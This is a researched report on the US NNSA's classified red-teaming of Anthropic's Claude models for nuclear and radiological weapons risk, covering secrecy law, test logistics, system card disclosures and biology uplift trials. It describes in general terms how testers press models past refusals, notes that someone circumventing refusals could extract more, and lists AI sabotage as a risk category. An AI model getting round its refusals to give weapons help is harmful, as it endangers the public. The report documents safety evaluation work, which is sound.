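# The classified testing of Claude for nuclear risk by Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration

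## Why nuclear knowledge in AI models is tested by the government in secret

Since 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, have tested whether the private company Anthropic's Claude AI models could help someone make a nuclear weapon or a radiological device. They question the models on a computing system that can hold top-secret information and is not connected to the public internet. The results are secret. Public information comes from statements by the two parties, short passages in Anthropic's reports on its models, the company's August 2025 account of a misuse detector, and some press coverage.

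Anthropic tests Claude for most other dangers itself, or pays outside firms to do so, and publishes many of the scores. The US government tests Claude for nuclear risk in secret because graders need to know the correct answers, and American secrecy law restricts who can know them.

### The agency and the company

The NNSA maintains the US stockpile of nuclear weapons and tries to stop other people from getting or using such weapons. In a report on its work against nuclear threats, the NNSA (2017) argued that the facilities and science behind the stockpile also serve counterterrorism and nonproliferation, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Someone who knows in detail why a weapon works is well placed to judge whether someone else's design would work.

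Much of this knowledge is in the DOE's national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do the core weapons science. In a later edition of the report, the NNSA (2019) called its laboratories, plants and sites crucial to understanding how threats evolve, and argued that the country needed their scientific base to avoid "technology surprise".

The NNSA's Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation handles the nuclear threat from terrorists and from states that want the bomb. According to its web page, *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation*, the office manages the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, on-call specialists who can search for a hidden device and disable it. It also contains the Office of Nuclear Threat Science, whose experts study improvised nuclear devices, radiological devices and the weapons of states with new nuclear programmes. They help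 intelligence agencies spot troubling activity before it becomes operational. Judging an AI model's answers about weapons is close to work that these people already do. The Future of Life Institute's profile of the agency, *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)*, lists red-teaming among the ways the counterterrorism office studies AI's effect on nuclear threats.

Claude, made by the American AI developer Anthropic, is a large language model, a program that learned from a vast amount of text to answer questions, write and reason in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a report on a model from early 2025, describes the training data as public material from the internet, data from contractors and other third parties, and data that Anthropic generated itself. So there is no reason to think that anyone deliberately taught Claude nuclear secrets. The concern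 is what a capable model can do with information that is already available.

### What the testers look for

Nuclear physics has mostly peaceful uses. A student who asks how fission works, a hospital physicist and a would-be bomb-maker may all start with the same question. The danger is that a model could give the bomb-maker missing knowledge, combine scattered public information into a usable plan, or correct the plan when it goes wrong. Anthropic studies whether a model can help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, complete long tasks with many steps, any of which may fail.

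A nuclear weapon produces a nuclear explosion, while a radiological device, or "dirty bomb", only spreads radioactive material. A dirty bomb does far less damage, but its ingredients are much easier to obtain. Knowledge is only one of the obstacles to building a nuclear weapon. The NNSA considers terrorists unlikely to steal or buy a significant quantity of weapons-usable material, though it adds that a hostile government might help them.

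Testers try to measure uplift, which is the help a model gives someone towards a harmful goal beyond what they could manage without it. A model that repeats an encyclopedia article provides no uplift, however alarming the article looks. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions also provides none, and may even set a bomb-maker back.

The usual method is red-teaming, in which experts act as adversaries and try to make a system do what it should not. Here they ask the model weapons-related questions, press it when it refuses, and judge its answers. Developers then report on such tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

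### Why a company cannot mark the answers alone

To test whether Claude can explain a difficult step in making a nuclear weapon, an Anthropic researcher needs the right answer to compare with Claude's, and in the cases that matter most that answer is a government secret. Even to write a good question, she must already know which steps are difficult and where beginners fail. If Claude replies with a fluent, detailed page, the page may be correct, contain an error that would delay a terrorist group by a year, or repeat a mistake that has circulated on the internet for decades. A lay reader cannot tell which, and a good physicist who has never worked on weapons may not be able to either.

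The legal basis for this secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts information on a whole subject. The Department of Energy (DOE) regulation under the Act, in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Only the DOE can decide that information is Restricted Data or declassify it, and the information does not become public automatically with age, according to the DOE's guide for newly cleared staff, *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010). The DOE may also classify information that a private party produced without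 a government contract, but the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make that decision personally and in writing. The Act makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to pass on Restricted Data, and the offence in govinfo's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to people who hold the data "lawfully or unlawfully".

The DOE presumes that basic physics, most civilian power reactor technology and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are unclassified, but that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of the critical steps in producing the material are classified. A company can therefore test a model fairly freely on textbook knowledge, but struggles to do so at about the point where the accuracy of an answer would matter to a bomb-maker.

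If Claude's page is correct, the log on the researcher's computer may contain Restricted Data. The regulation applies to anyone who generates material that might contain it, including electronic records. Until a trained reviewer has looked at such a record, its holder must protect it at the highest level of secrecy it might need. Anyone who wants to publish it must first send it to the DOE for review. An ordinary software company lacks the reviewers, rooms and computers for this. It also cannot simply acquire the secrets. Govinfo's *Security restrictions*, another section of the Act, requires the DOE's contractors and licensees to agree in writing to keep Restricted Data from anyone who has not passed the government's vetting.

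The regulation also bears on whether Anthropic could hire a retired weapons designer to say if Claude's answers are correct. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data that they come across in open publications, because the confirmation can do more damage than the publication did. The rule concerns open literature and may not strictly cover a chatbot's private reply, but the same reasoning applies. Marking an answer correct confirms what was only a guess, and a list of confirmed answers comes close to an answer key.

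Facts that are harmless individually can also become classified in combination. The DOE's regulation allows this when the "selection, arrangement, or completeness" of a collection adds enough value. When someone asks a language model for a plan, it more or less selects and arranges public facts. A tester could therefore be badly wrong to declare an answer safe because every statement in it appears in the open literature.

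OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gives a fairly good idea of how far a company can get without the government. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists to question a version of its o1 model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They held 42 conversations and rated each one on OpenAI's risk scale. Four were first rated high, but additional experts lowered those ratings, and the final count was 32 low and 10 medium. OpenAI also gave the model two multiple-choice tests written by a nuclear security researcher at MIT. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert knowledge and practical know-how not found in textbooks, and the release version of o1 got 70% of these right.

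This testing suggests that a developer can do some serious work alone. But OpenAI used no classified information, which it said "limits our ability to assess certain steps in the weapons development process". It concluded that the release version could not meaningfully help anyone develop such weapons, but cautioned that it could judge only what it was able to test and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the DOE. The 70% score has the same limit. It measures how well the model knows material that an academic could write about openly, and gives little idea of how the model would do on classified material.

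Anthropic turned to the NNSA to test Claude because, as it explained in August 2025, the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes these risks hard to evaluate for "a private company acting alone". NNSA staff can ask Claude classified questions inside a secure system, compare its replies with what they know, and keep the whole record there. As a result, almost nobody else can check the work. Anthropic says it receives only high-level metrics and guidance.

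### What Anthropic's own rules required in early 2024

No law required Anthropic to have Claude tested in this way, but the company had committed itself to looking for dangerous abilities. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to match its safeguards to the dangers of each model, and to pause training or delay a release if the safeguards fell behind. The policy covered catastrophes, meaning roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

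The policy ranks models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale that Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but does not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. The dangerous information it gives out could also be found with a search engine or is too unreliable to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. ASL-3 requires much stronger protection against theft and misuse of the model.

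The policy treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons unevenly. Anthropic named biological weapons as its "first area of effort" and was already developing tests for them with outside experts. For the other fields, it expected to work with specialists "in the near future", before the risks became substantial. A firmer requirement applied only to models that had reached ASL-3. Anthropic would release such a model only if world-class experts tried and failed to get seriously useful help from it on topics including extreme CBRN risks. It expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. Anthropic also raised the possibility of measuring uplift directly, through controlled experiments comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. The company has since revised the policy more than once, beginning with the *Responsible Scaling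 Policy* of October 2024.

One difference between ASL-2 and ASL-3 is whether a model's hard-to-find information is reliable enough to use. Anthropic could not judge that reliability for nuclear weapons, so it needed an outside assessment to apply its own policy.

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so Anthropic could run the experiment itself. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, it gave volunteers 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% with the internet alone and 50% with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Anthropic withheld some of its CBRN thresholds and results, but it published these scores and the cut-offs it had set for judging them. For nuclear and radiological risk, it ran no tests of its own and published no scores.

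## 2024: the pilot with Claude 3 Sonnet and its public announcement

Anthropic first made the pilot public on 14 November 2024 through Axios, whose article *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* is still the fullest account of it. Anthropic said that NNSA staff had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. The pilot would run through February 2025, which gave the testers time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model introduced in June. Axios at first called the February date an extension and later corrected this. The correction matters a little because an extension could have been a sign that the testers had found something worth more of their time.

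Both models seem to have been on sale before the NNSA tested them. Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March 2024, was the middle of three sizes of Claude 3, so the testers did not start with Anthropic's strongest model. Their tests could show Anthropic that a product in public use was dangerous, but they came too late to delay its release. By contrast, the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, were for tests before release.

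### What each side said

Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, told Axios that American companies lead in developing frontier models, but the government has "unique expertise needed to evaluate AI systems for certain national security risks". She expected the work to help developers build stronger safeguards.

Wendin Smith, the NNSA's associate administrator for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for the agency. She was responsible for the office whose scientists study improvised nuclear devices. She said that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation", and that testing whether AI can generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks was a national security imperative. Her statement is the best public evidence from the government that the pilot took place, although, as quoted, it does not include a date, model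 or result.

The government's own publications add very little. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a Department of Energy press release of 25 October, announced that a new presidential memorandum had put the NNSA in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. The pilot was then about six months old, but the release did not mention it or name Anthropic. A later department web page, *AI*, describes the NNSA's role in nearly the same way and also names no company. The NNSA page on Smith's office covers search teams, forensics and foreign training courses at some length but does not mention language models.

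In May 2025, Teresa Robbins, then acting administrator of the NNSA, told a House subcommittee that the agency was using "innovative red-teaming techniques" to reduce the risk that an adversary or a non-state group would use AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction (Robbins, 2025, *Testimony Statement of Teresa Robbins*). She gave this half a sentence and did not say whose AI the agency had tested.

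The NNSA does not appear to have published a page on the pilot, so the information about its dates and the choice of models comes from Anthropic. A senior official confirmed only the general nature of the work.

### February or April 2024

Anthropic gave two starting dates for its work with the NNSA in the same week. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, launched in February 2025, it wrote that it had maintained "a formal partnership" with the NNSA since February 2024. In a post about the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, an event where researchers from the national laboratories tried out AI models, it wrote that in April 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the NNSA and the laboratories on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment.

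The two sides most likely signed an agreement in February 2024 and began testing in April. This is an inference, because the agreement is not public and neither side has explained the gap. Testing in February would have required a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Installing Claude on a secure system and getting permission to run it there would also almost certainly have taken at least a few weeks. A February agreement would also mean that a pilot ending in February 2025 lasted one year, a natural length for a trial.

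A statement Anthropic made in August 2025 fits less well. The company wrote that it had "partnered" with the NNSA "last April", and it must have meant April 2024, since it went on to describe a full year of red-teaming. This wording dates the partnership itself to April, not only the testing. Perhaps different people at Anthropic counted from different events. The two-month difference doesn't matter for most purposes, but a start date is clearer when it specifies whether it refers to the partnership or the testing.

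The NNSA was preparing for this kind of work before April. The Future of Life Institute quotes the Department of Energy's March 2024 budget request, which asked for more counterterrorism funding, including for the ability to red-team a wide range of "open-source and industry" AI systems. The agency evidently expected to test other models besides Claude.

The pilot's planned end date of February 2025 is also uncertain. Axios noted in November 2024 that it was unclear whether safety-testing partnerships would survive the change of president in January. The work did continue, and Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (19 March 2025) described the NNSA as still evaluating Claude in a classified environment.

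### How a commercial model gets into a top-secret environment

People normally use Claude over the internet. Their questions go to a commercial data centre, where the model runs, and the answers come back. Whoever operates the servers can keep a copy of both. An NNSA specialist cannot ask Claude a classified question this way, because sending it would put it outside the government's control.

The alternative is to bring the model to the classified information. A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, plus software that uses them to produce text. Engineers can copy the file onto computers inside an isolated network, where the model runs without any contact with its maker. It also does not learn from its users unless somebody trains it further. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that William Chappell, a technology chief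 at Microsoft, stressed this point about an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that his company built for US intelligence agencies. He explained that the model could read the files officials gave it but could not learn from them, so one user's secrets would not appear in another user's answers.

Axios reported that Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing business of one of its main investors. Axios did not describe the technical work. AWS runs separate clouds for classified data, one up to Secret and another up to Top Secret, and claims to have been the first cloud provider accredited at every level of US government classification. A company with such a partner does not have to build its own secure facility. Microsoft, which built its own system, spent 18 months on its isolated GPT-4 and overhauled a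 supercomputer in Iowa.

AWS's January 2025 post *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the clearest public description of Claude inside such a cloud. Bedrock lets customers send questions to AI models from several developers, and AWS was opening it to government customers in its Top Secret cloud. AWS promised not to keep customers' questions and material, use them to improve the models, or share them with the models' developers. It encrypts the data, and customers can use their own keys. If AWS keeps these promises, Anthropic cannot see what an official asks Claude on this service or what Claude replies.

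The testers must have started under some arrangement that predated the Bedrock service, which opened about nine months after the testing began. The service offered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while the NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has described the earlier arrangement. The environment was top secret and AWS helped to prepare the model, but it is not public whether the computers belonged to AWS, the NNSA or a national laboratory.

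It is also unclear whether the testers could enter Restricted Data. Top Secret is a level of secrecy, while Restricted Data is a separate legal category, and approval to hold one does not automatically cover the other. In June 2026, more than two years after the pilot began, NNSA announced a cloud, built with AWS, for information that is both Secret and Restricted Data (NNSA 2026). The agency called it the first cloud environment to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data, meaning approval for use across its sites. The testers may have worked on a smaller system with its own approval, or they may have kept Restricted Data out of their questions. In the second case, the pilot would have been less thorough than the words "top secret" suggest.

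The arrangement also limits what a developer can learn from a test. When Anthropic hires outside experts to question Claude about biological weapons over an ordinary connection, its staff can read the conversations, check whether a grader was too harsh, put the same questions to the next model, and use a bad answer to improve Claude's training. Anthropic can't do any of this with the NNSA's tests. If Claude gave a dangerous answer in the secure environment, Anthropic might learn the general area of the problem, but would probably never see the answer.

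### Was Claude the first?

Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Microsoft had made a very similar claim six months earlier.

Manson reported for Bloomberg on 7 May 2024 that Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 had gone live on 2 May. About 10,000 people could in theory get access to it. Chappell said it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. GPT-4 was a frontier model by any ordinary standard in the spring of 2024, so Anthropic's claim cannot be defended by arguing that GPT-4 was not one.

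The NNSA's specialists may have been questioning Claude on a secure system in April. If so, they were ahead of Microsoft by between a few days and a month, and Chappell was wrong. He could easily not have known, because Anthropic and the NNSA said nothing until November. Axios reported that the red-teaming began in April, but the first sessions could have used unclassified questions on an ordinary connection. Anthropic's post on the AI Jam ties April more closely to the Top Secret environment, though April may be when the collaboration began and not when the first classified session took place.

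A second defence of the claim depends on the word "used". Microsoft's model was running, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reports that Defense Department officials, too, could use the model only after accreditation. Chappell declined to predict when accreditation would come, because the government controlled the process. So Claude could have been the first frontier model that officials used on a top-secret system, even if GPT-4 was the first installed on one.

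On this evidence, Anthropic's claim is possible but unproven, and the company was right to call it a belief. In February 2025 Anthropic published a version that is easier to defend, claiming only to have been the first frontier developer to work with the NNSA and the national laboratories on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. Microsoft's service, which was meant to help intelligence and defence staff with their work, does not contradict this, and neither do OpenAI's unclassified nuclear tests of o1.

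The pilot is easily confused with another government use of Claude, announced a week before the NNSA story. On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and the data-analysis contractor Palantir said that US intelligence and defence agencies would get access to Claude on AWS. TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024) reproduces their announcement, which covered the Claude 3 and 3.5 models and tasks such as processing large amounts of complex data. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reports that the system was rated Impact Level 6, a Defense Department standard. Such systems hold information up to Secret, one step below Top Secret, as OODA Loop explained at the time, and AWS gives the same limit for its own Secret cloud. The Palantir service therefore has no bearing on who was first at Top Secret. It also had a different purpose,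 since its users would use Claude for their work, while the NNSA was testing whether it was dangerous.

### What neither side has disclosed

Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because the testing was sensitive, according to Axios. That is understandable, since answers marked right or wrong could help someone build a bomb.

Almost every other detail of the test is missing too. Neither side has published the number of testers, the laboratories they came from, or the hours they spent. The questions are secret, as one would expect, but neither side has given even a rough breakdown of them between nuclear weapons, radiological devices and the production of material. They also have not said how the testers graded the answers or what result would have counted as alarming. Some of this may be secret for good reason, but the number of testers seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and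 OpenAI published that figure for its own nuclear red-teaming, along with the number of conversations.

Competent people can disagree about how dangerous an answer is, as OpenAI's graders did over o1. Readers therefore need to know whether one person or several graded each of Claude's replies and, if several, how they resolved disagreements.

Another gap is whether the NNSA tested the ordinary version of Claude, which normally declines to help with weapons, or a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes it refuse. Repeated refusals from the ordinary version would show that the safeguards held against those testers during the test, but would give little idea of what information the model could provide. Someone who later found a way around the refusals might get much more out of it. Developers can measure what the model can provide by testing a helpful-only version, but that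 does not show how the public product behaves, so a thorough evaluation would use both.

The statements from Anthropic and Smith do not settle whether the NNSA tested Claude with its safeguards on or a helpful-only version. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it used a helpful-only model "when available" in its CBRN evaluations, but this describes the company's own practice, and Anthropic ran no nuclear tests itself. In November 2024, Anthropic told Axios that the aim was to make sure Claude was not sharing dangerous information, which sounds like a test of the product with its safeguards on. That same month, Smith spoke of AI's ability to generate risky outputs, which sounds more like a test of what the model can do.

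The public also cannot tell whether the NNSA measured uplift directly. An expert who questions Claude can judge whether an answer is correct and hard to find elsewhere, but measuring uplift directly would require a controlled trial like Anthropic's for biological weapons. In its March 2025 post, Anthropic said that it had shared what it learned from finding and reducing risks in the other CBRN fields, and that the NNSA adapted this to the nuclear field. Anthropic did not say which methods the agency adopted. A nuclear uplift trial would be awkward to run, because if volunteers without clearances produced a good plan for a weapon, the plan itself might be Restricted Data, which they are not allowed to read.

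Other government testers were more open about the same family of models. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, while the NNSA's pilot was still running. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives an overview of their methods and a snapshot of their findings in each field they tested. The NNSA has not published even an outline of its method, though it has more to keep secret than the institutes did.

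### The promise to share the findings

In November 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could do their own testing. It did not name the laboratories or say when it would share the findings.

There is no public sign that anyone received the pilot's findings. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said it gave its complete CBRN assessment to its outside red-teaming and evaluation partners. That assessment may have included a summary of the nuclear work, but Anthropic did not say so. Scientists from several national laboratories tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own research problems at the AI Jam, but that event was meant to give Anthropic feedback on Claude's usefulness to science.

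Anthropic came closest to fulfilling this in August 2025, when it said it would share its approach to detecting dangerous nuclear conversations with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier models, and make resources available to other companies. This would help other developers monitor their users, but they would not learn what the NNSA had found out about Claude or how to run a similar test.

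Anthropic may have promised more than it could deliver. The company has few detailed findings to share, and the government would decide whether to release the rest more widely. Scientists with clearances at the national laboratories may well have seen the full results through the NNSA, but there would be no public record of that.

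## 2025 and 2026: testing of later Claude models and what Anthropic reported

After the pilot, Anthropic's system cards became the most regular public source on the NNSA's testing. The card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has one five-sentence paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. In it, Anthropic stated that it did not run its own tests for nuclear risk, that the NNSA evaluated its models under a formal partnership, and that the results would stay unpublished. It added that, to protect sensitive nuclear information, "NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic".

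Anthropic did not define "metrics" or "guidance". A metric might be the share of questions that Claude answered correctly, or a rating such as low or medium risk. Guidance might be a list of subjects on which Claude should be more careful. From figures like these, Anthropic could tell that a new model had scored higher than the last one but not which answers had improved, so it would have to rely on the NNSA to judge whether the improvement would matter to a bomb-maker.

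Anthropic wrote that the results inform "the co-development of targeted safety measures". In August 2025 it announced one such measure, a classifier that flags worrying nuclear conversations. In the card, Anthropic gave no example of a change to Claude itself that followed from an NNSA test.

### The same paragraph in four system cards

Anthropic repeated the paragraph almost word for word in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May. It did so again in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May Anthropic wrote that it did not run "internal evaluations" of nuclear risk "internally", and by November it had removed the repetition. It also added a link to its announcement of the classifier in the two later cards. All three cards kept the February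 2024 start date, the phrase "high-level metrics and guidance" and a closing sentence praising the partnership.

The paragraph on chemical weapons, just above the nuclear one, changed more. In the first two cards, Anthropic wrote that it ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes. In the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it no longer mentioned the institutes and wrote that it monitors for chemical risks. Anthropic was therefore revising this part of the card but left the nuclear paragraph alone, presumably because its arrangement with the NNSA had not changed.

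None of the four versions includes any facts about the specific model its card describes. Anthropic wrote that the NNSA evaluates "our AI models", without naming one, so the paragraph in the Opus 4 card is not evidence that the NNSA tested Opus 4 before or after its release. Anthropic was more specific about biology. Its list of biology tests for Opus 4.5 includes a red-teaming exercise with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

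The best evidence that the NNSA went on to test newer models comes from outside the cards. In its August 2025 post about the classifier, *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership*, Anthropic wrote that it continued to work with the NNSA on the evaluations. Marina Favaro, the Anthropic policy head who had announced the pilot, told the magazine WIRED that the NNSA had been red-teaming "successive Claude models in their secure cloud environment" and giving Anthropic feedback. Her words appear in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, an extract from the WIRED article published by the aggregator Briefly.

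Favaro did not list the models, and "successive" could mean every major release or only two or three. Her phrase "their secure cloud environment" suggests that the NNSA controls the system Claude runs on, though people often speak of a cloud they rent as their own.

The cards are also weak evidence about when the testing might have stopped. Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 card on 6 March 2026, after the federal government had banned its technology, and the card's nuclear paragraph still described the partnership in the present tense. But the corrections concerned scores on a web-search test, so whoever made them had no need to look at that paragraph.

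### How a secret result can enter a release decision

Anthropic decides in several steps which safeguards a new model needs. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote a report on its dangerous abilities, which the Alignment Stress Testing team then criticised. The results were complicated enough that the two teams exchanged several rounds of comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, received the report and the critique and made the decision. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, supervised the process.

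Anthropic could use an NNSA rating at the first step, since it counts outside assessments as evidence. Its decision-makers would not need to know the questions behind the rating, much as an employer can accept a security clearance without seeing the file. If the NNSA reported that Claude gave substantial help with a weapon, Anthropic could strengthen the safeguards or delay the release without seeing the dangerous answers.

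The arrangement mainly weakens the second step, because the Alignment Stress Testing team can criticise only a summary of a nuclear result. The team can ask the NNSA to explain a surprising figure, but the agency decides how much to reveal. By the time of Opus 4.6, three teams had taken over the first step, covering biology, cyberattacks and "Takeoff Intel". Anthropic did not name a team for nuclear risk.

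Anthropic has not described a case in which an NNSA result changed a release decision, or said whether any result arrived in time to do so. In the pilot, the NNSA seems to have tested models that were already on sale. If it continued to do so, a rating for one model could influence only the safeguards added later or the decision about the next model.

Anthropic's release decisions offer limited evidence about the nuclear results. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards because it judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. The weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them, so the judgment formally covered nuclear weapons. Anthropic is unlikely to have written it after a plainly alarming report from the NNSA.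 But it could have written the same sentence after a reassuring result for 3.7 Sonnet or an older model, or with no recent nuclear result at all. The detailed reasons it gave in the system card were about biology.

### What Anthropic published about biology

The May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 shows how much more the public can learn when a company publishes its results. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not concluded that it was. It described the step as precautionary and provisional. Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model released alongside it, stayed at ASL-2.

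Anthropic repeated the bioweapon-planning trial it had run for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time with groups of eight to ten people, and Deloitte again marked the plans. The group with only internet access averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of assisted to unassisted scores, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Anthropic had also published limits, under which an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower limit, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures, but Anthropic considered the result too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

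Outsiders can check a fair amount of this. Dividing 63 by 25 gives about 2.5, as reported. Anthropic had published the same limits of 2.8 and 5 in the 3.7 Sonnet card three months earlier, so it did not move them to suit the new model. The groups were small, and Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 points, so the true ratio could easily be above 2.8, which seems a good argument for Anthropic's caution.

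The two cards also show that the measured uplift depends on the marking scheme. In February Anthropic put the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 2.1 times. In May, after Deloitte updated its marking scheme, the figure for the same model was 1.53, a drop of more than a quarter with no change to Claude. This is a reason to treat the 2.53 figure with some suspicion as well. If the NNSA revised how it grades Claude's answers, the public would never hear of it, and Anthropic might see only an unexplained drop in one of its metrics.

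Anthropic published detailed numbers from its biology trial, but outsiders cannot read the participants' plans or mark them again. Anthropic also set up the trial, recruited the participants through contractors and interpreted the scores, although it had a commercial interest in a reassuring outcome. The NNSA is a more independent tester, since it does not sell Claude and presumably has no reason to favor a reassuring result, but the public has no numbers from the nuclear testing.

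Nuclear risk played no visible part in the decision on Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards had "a particular focus on biological risk mitigation", and the evidence it presented was about viruses, biological weapons and laboratory work. It also said that several outside red-teaming partners had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not name those partners, so it is unclear whether the NNSA was one of them.

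The gap is wider at the next threshold, which Anthropic calls CBRN-4. A model crosses it by substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example by designing new weapons or removing technical barriers. States rather than lone amateurs have built the world's nuclear weapons, so this threshold seems to fit the nuclear danger at least as well as the lower one.

But Anthropic's public reasoning about CBRN-4 also concerns biological weapons. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic described the threshold as raising a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. It concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was less clear than it would like. This was partly because "information access restrictions" limited the company's understanding of who might run such a programme and what abilities they would need. The Atomic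 Energy Act makes this problem worse for nuclear weapons, and the NNSA is the partner best placed to help. Anthropic did not say whether the agency had advised it on state programmes.

Anthropic's confidence fell over the following months. In November 2025 it judged current models "significantly far away" from CBRN-4, but in the February 2026 card it called them only "short of" that threshold. The biology tests suggest why. Anthropic reported that its automated tests had mostly become so easy that they could no longer rule anything out. In a trial of creative biology, participants with Opus 4.6 did about twice as well as those without it, though the experts did not generally judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic also expected the next models to be harder to clear. Perhaps only the NNSA could say whether Claude was making similar progress on nuclear questions.

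### February 2026: a list of priorities without nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons had a formal place in Anthropic's safety rules until version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026, even though the published evidence concerned biology. The new version has Anthropic publish a regular Risk Report on its activities as a whole, covering its models' abilities and safeguards. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in the same month as the Opus 4.6 card.

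The report covers four categories of catastrophic risk, matching those in the policy. The first is that individuals or small groups with limited resources use Claude to make known chemical or biological weapons. The second is that better-resourced groups develop new ones, potentially far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The other two are sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations and the automation of research and development. Anthropic gave each category an overall rating, from "very low" for automated research to "low" with substantial uncertainty for new chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear and radiological weapons are not among the four categories, so they received no rating.

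In an appendix, Anthropic explained how it chooses priorities. It prefers to concentrate on a few risks, because analysing many more would mean "spreading ourselves thin". It looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and for threats to which AI clearly adds something beyond existing technology. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers how hard it would be to notice a threat early and respond, and whether work on one threat would help with others.

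These criteria explain why the list is short, but Anthropic did not say in the appendix which of them nuclear weapons failed to meet, or whether the NNSA's results had influenced the choice. Relations with the government are not among the criteria, though readers may suspect a connection because the federal government banned Anthropic's technology in the same month, February 2026.

The lack of in-house tests cannot be the whole explanation. Both of the new weapons categories include chemical weapons, even though Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it ran no specific internal evaluations of chemical risk either, because it prioritized biology.

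Anthropic did not declare a risk negligible by leaving it off the list. It wrote that catastrophic risks were not the only ones it considered important, and that its usage rules and other research addressed further concerns. The four categories do not prevent the NNSA from testing Claude or Anthropic from acting on what it learns.

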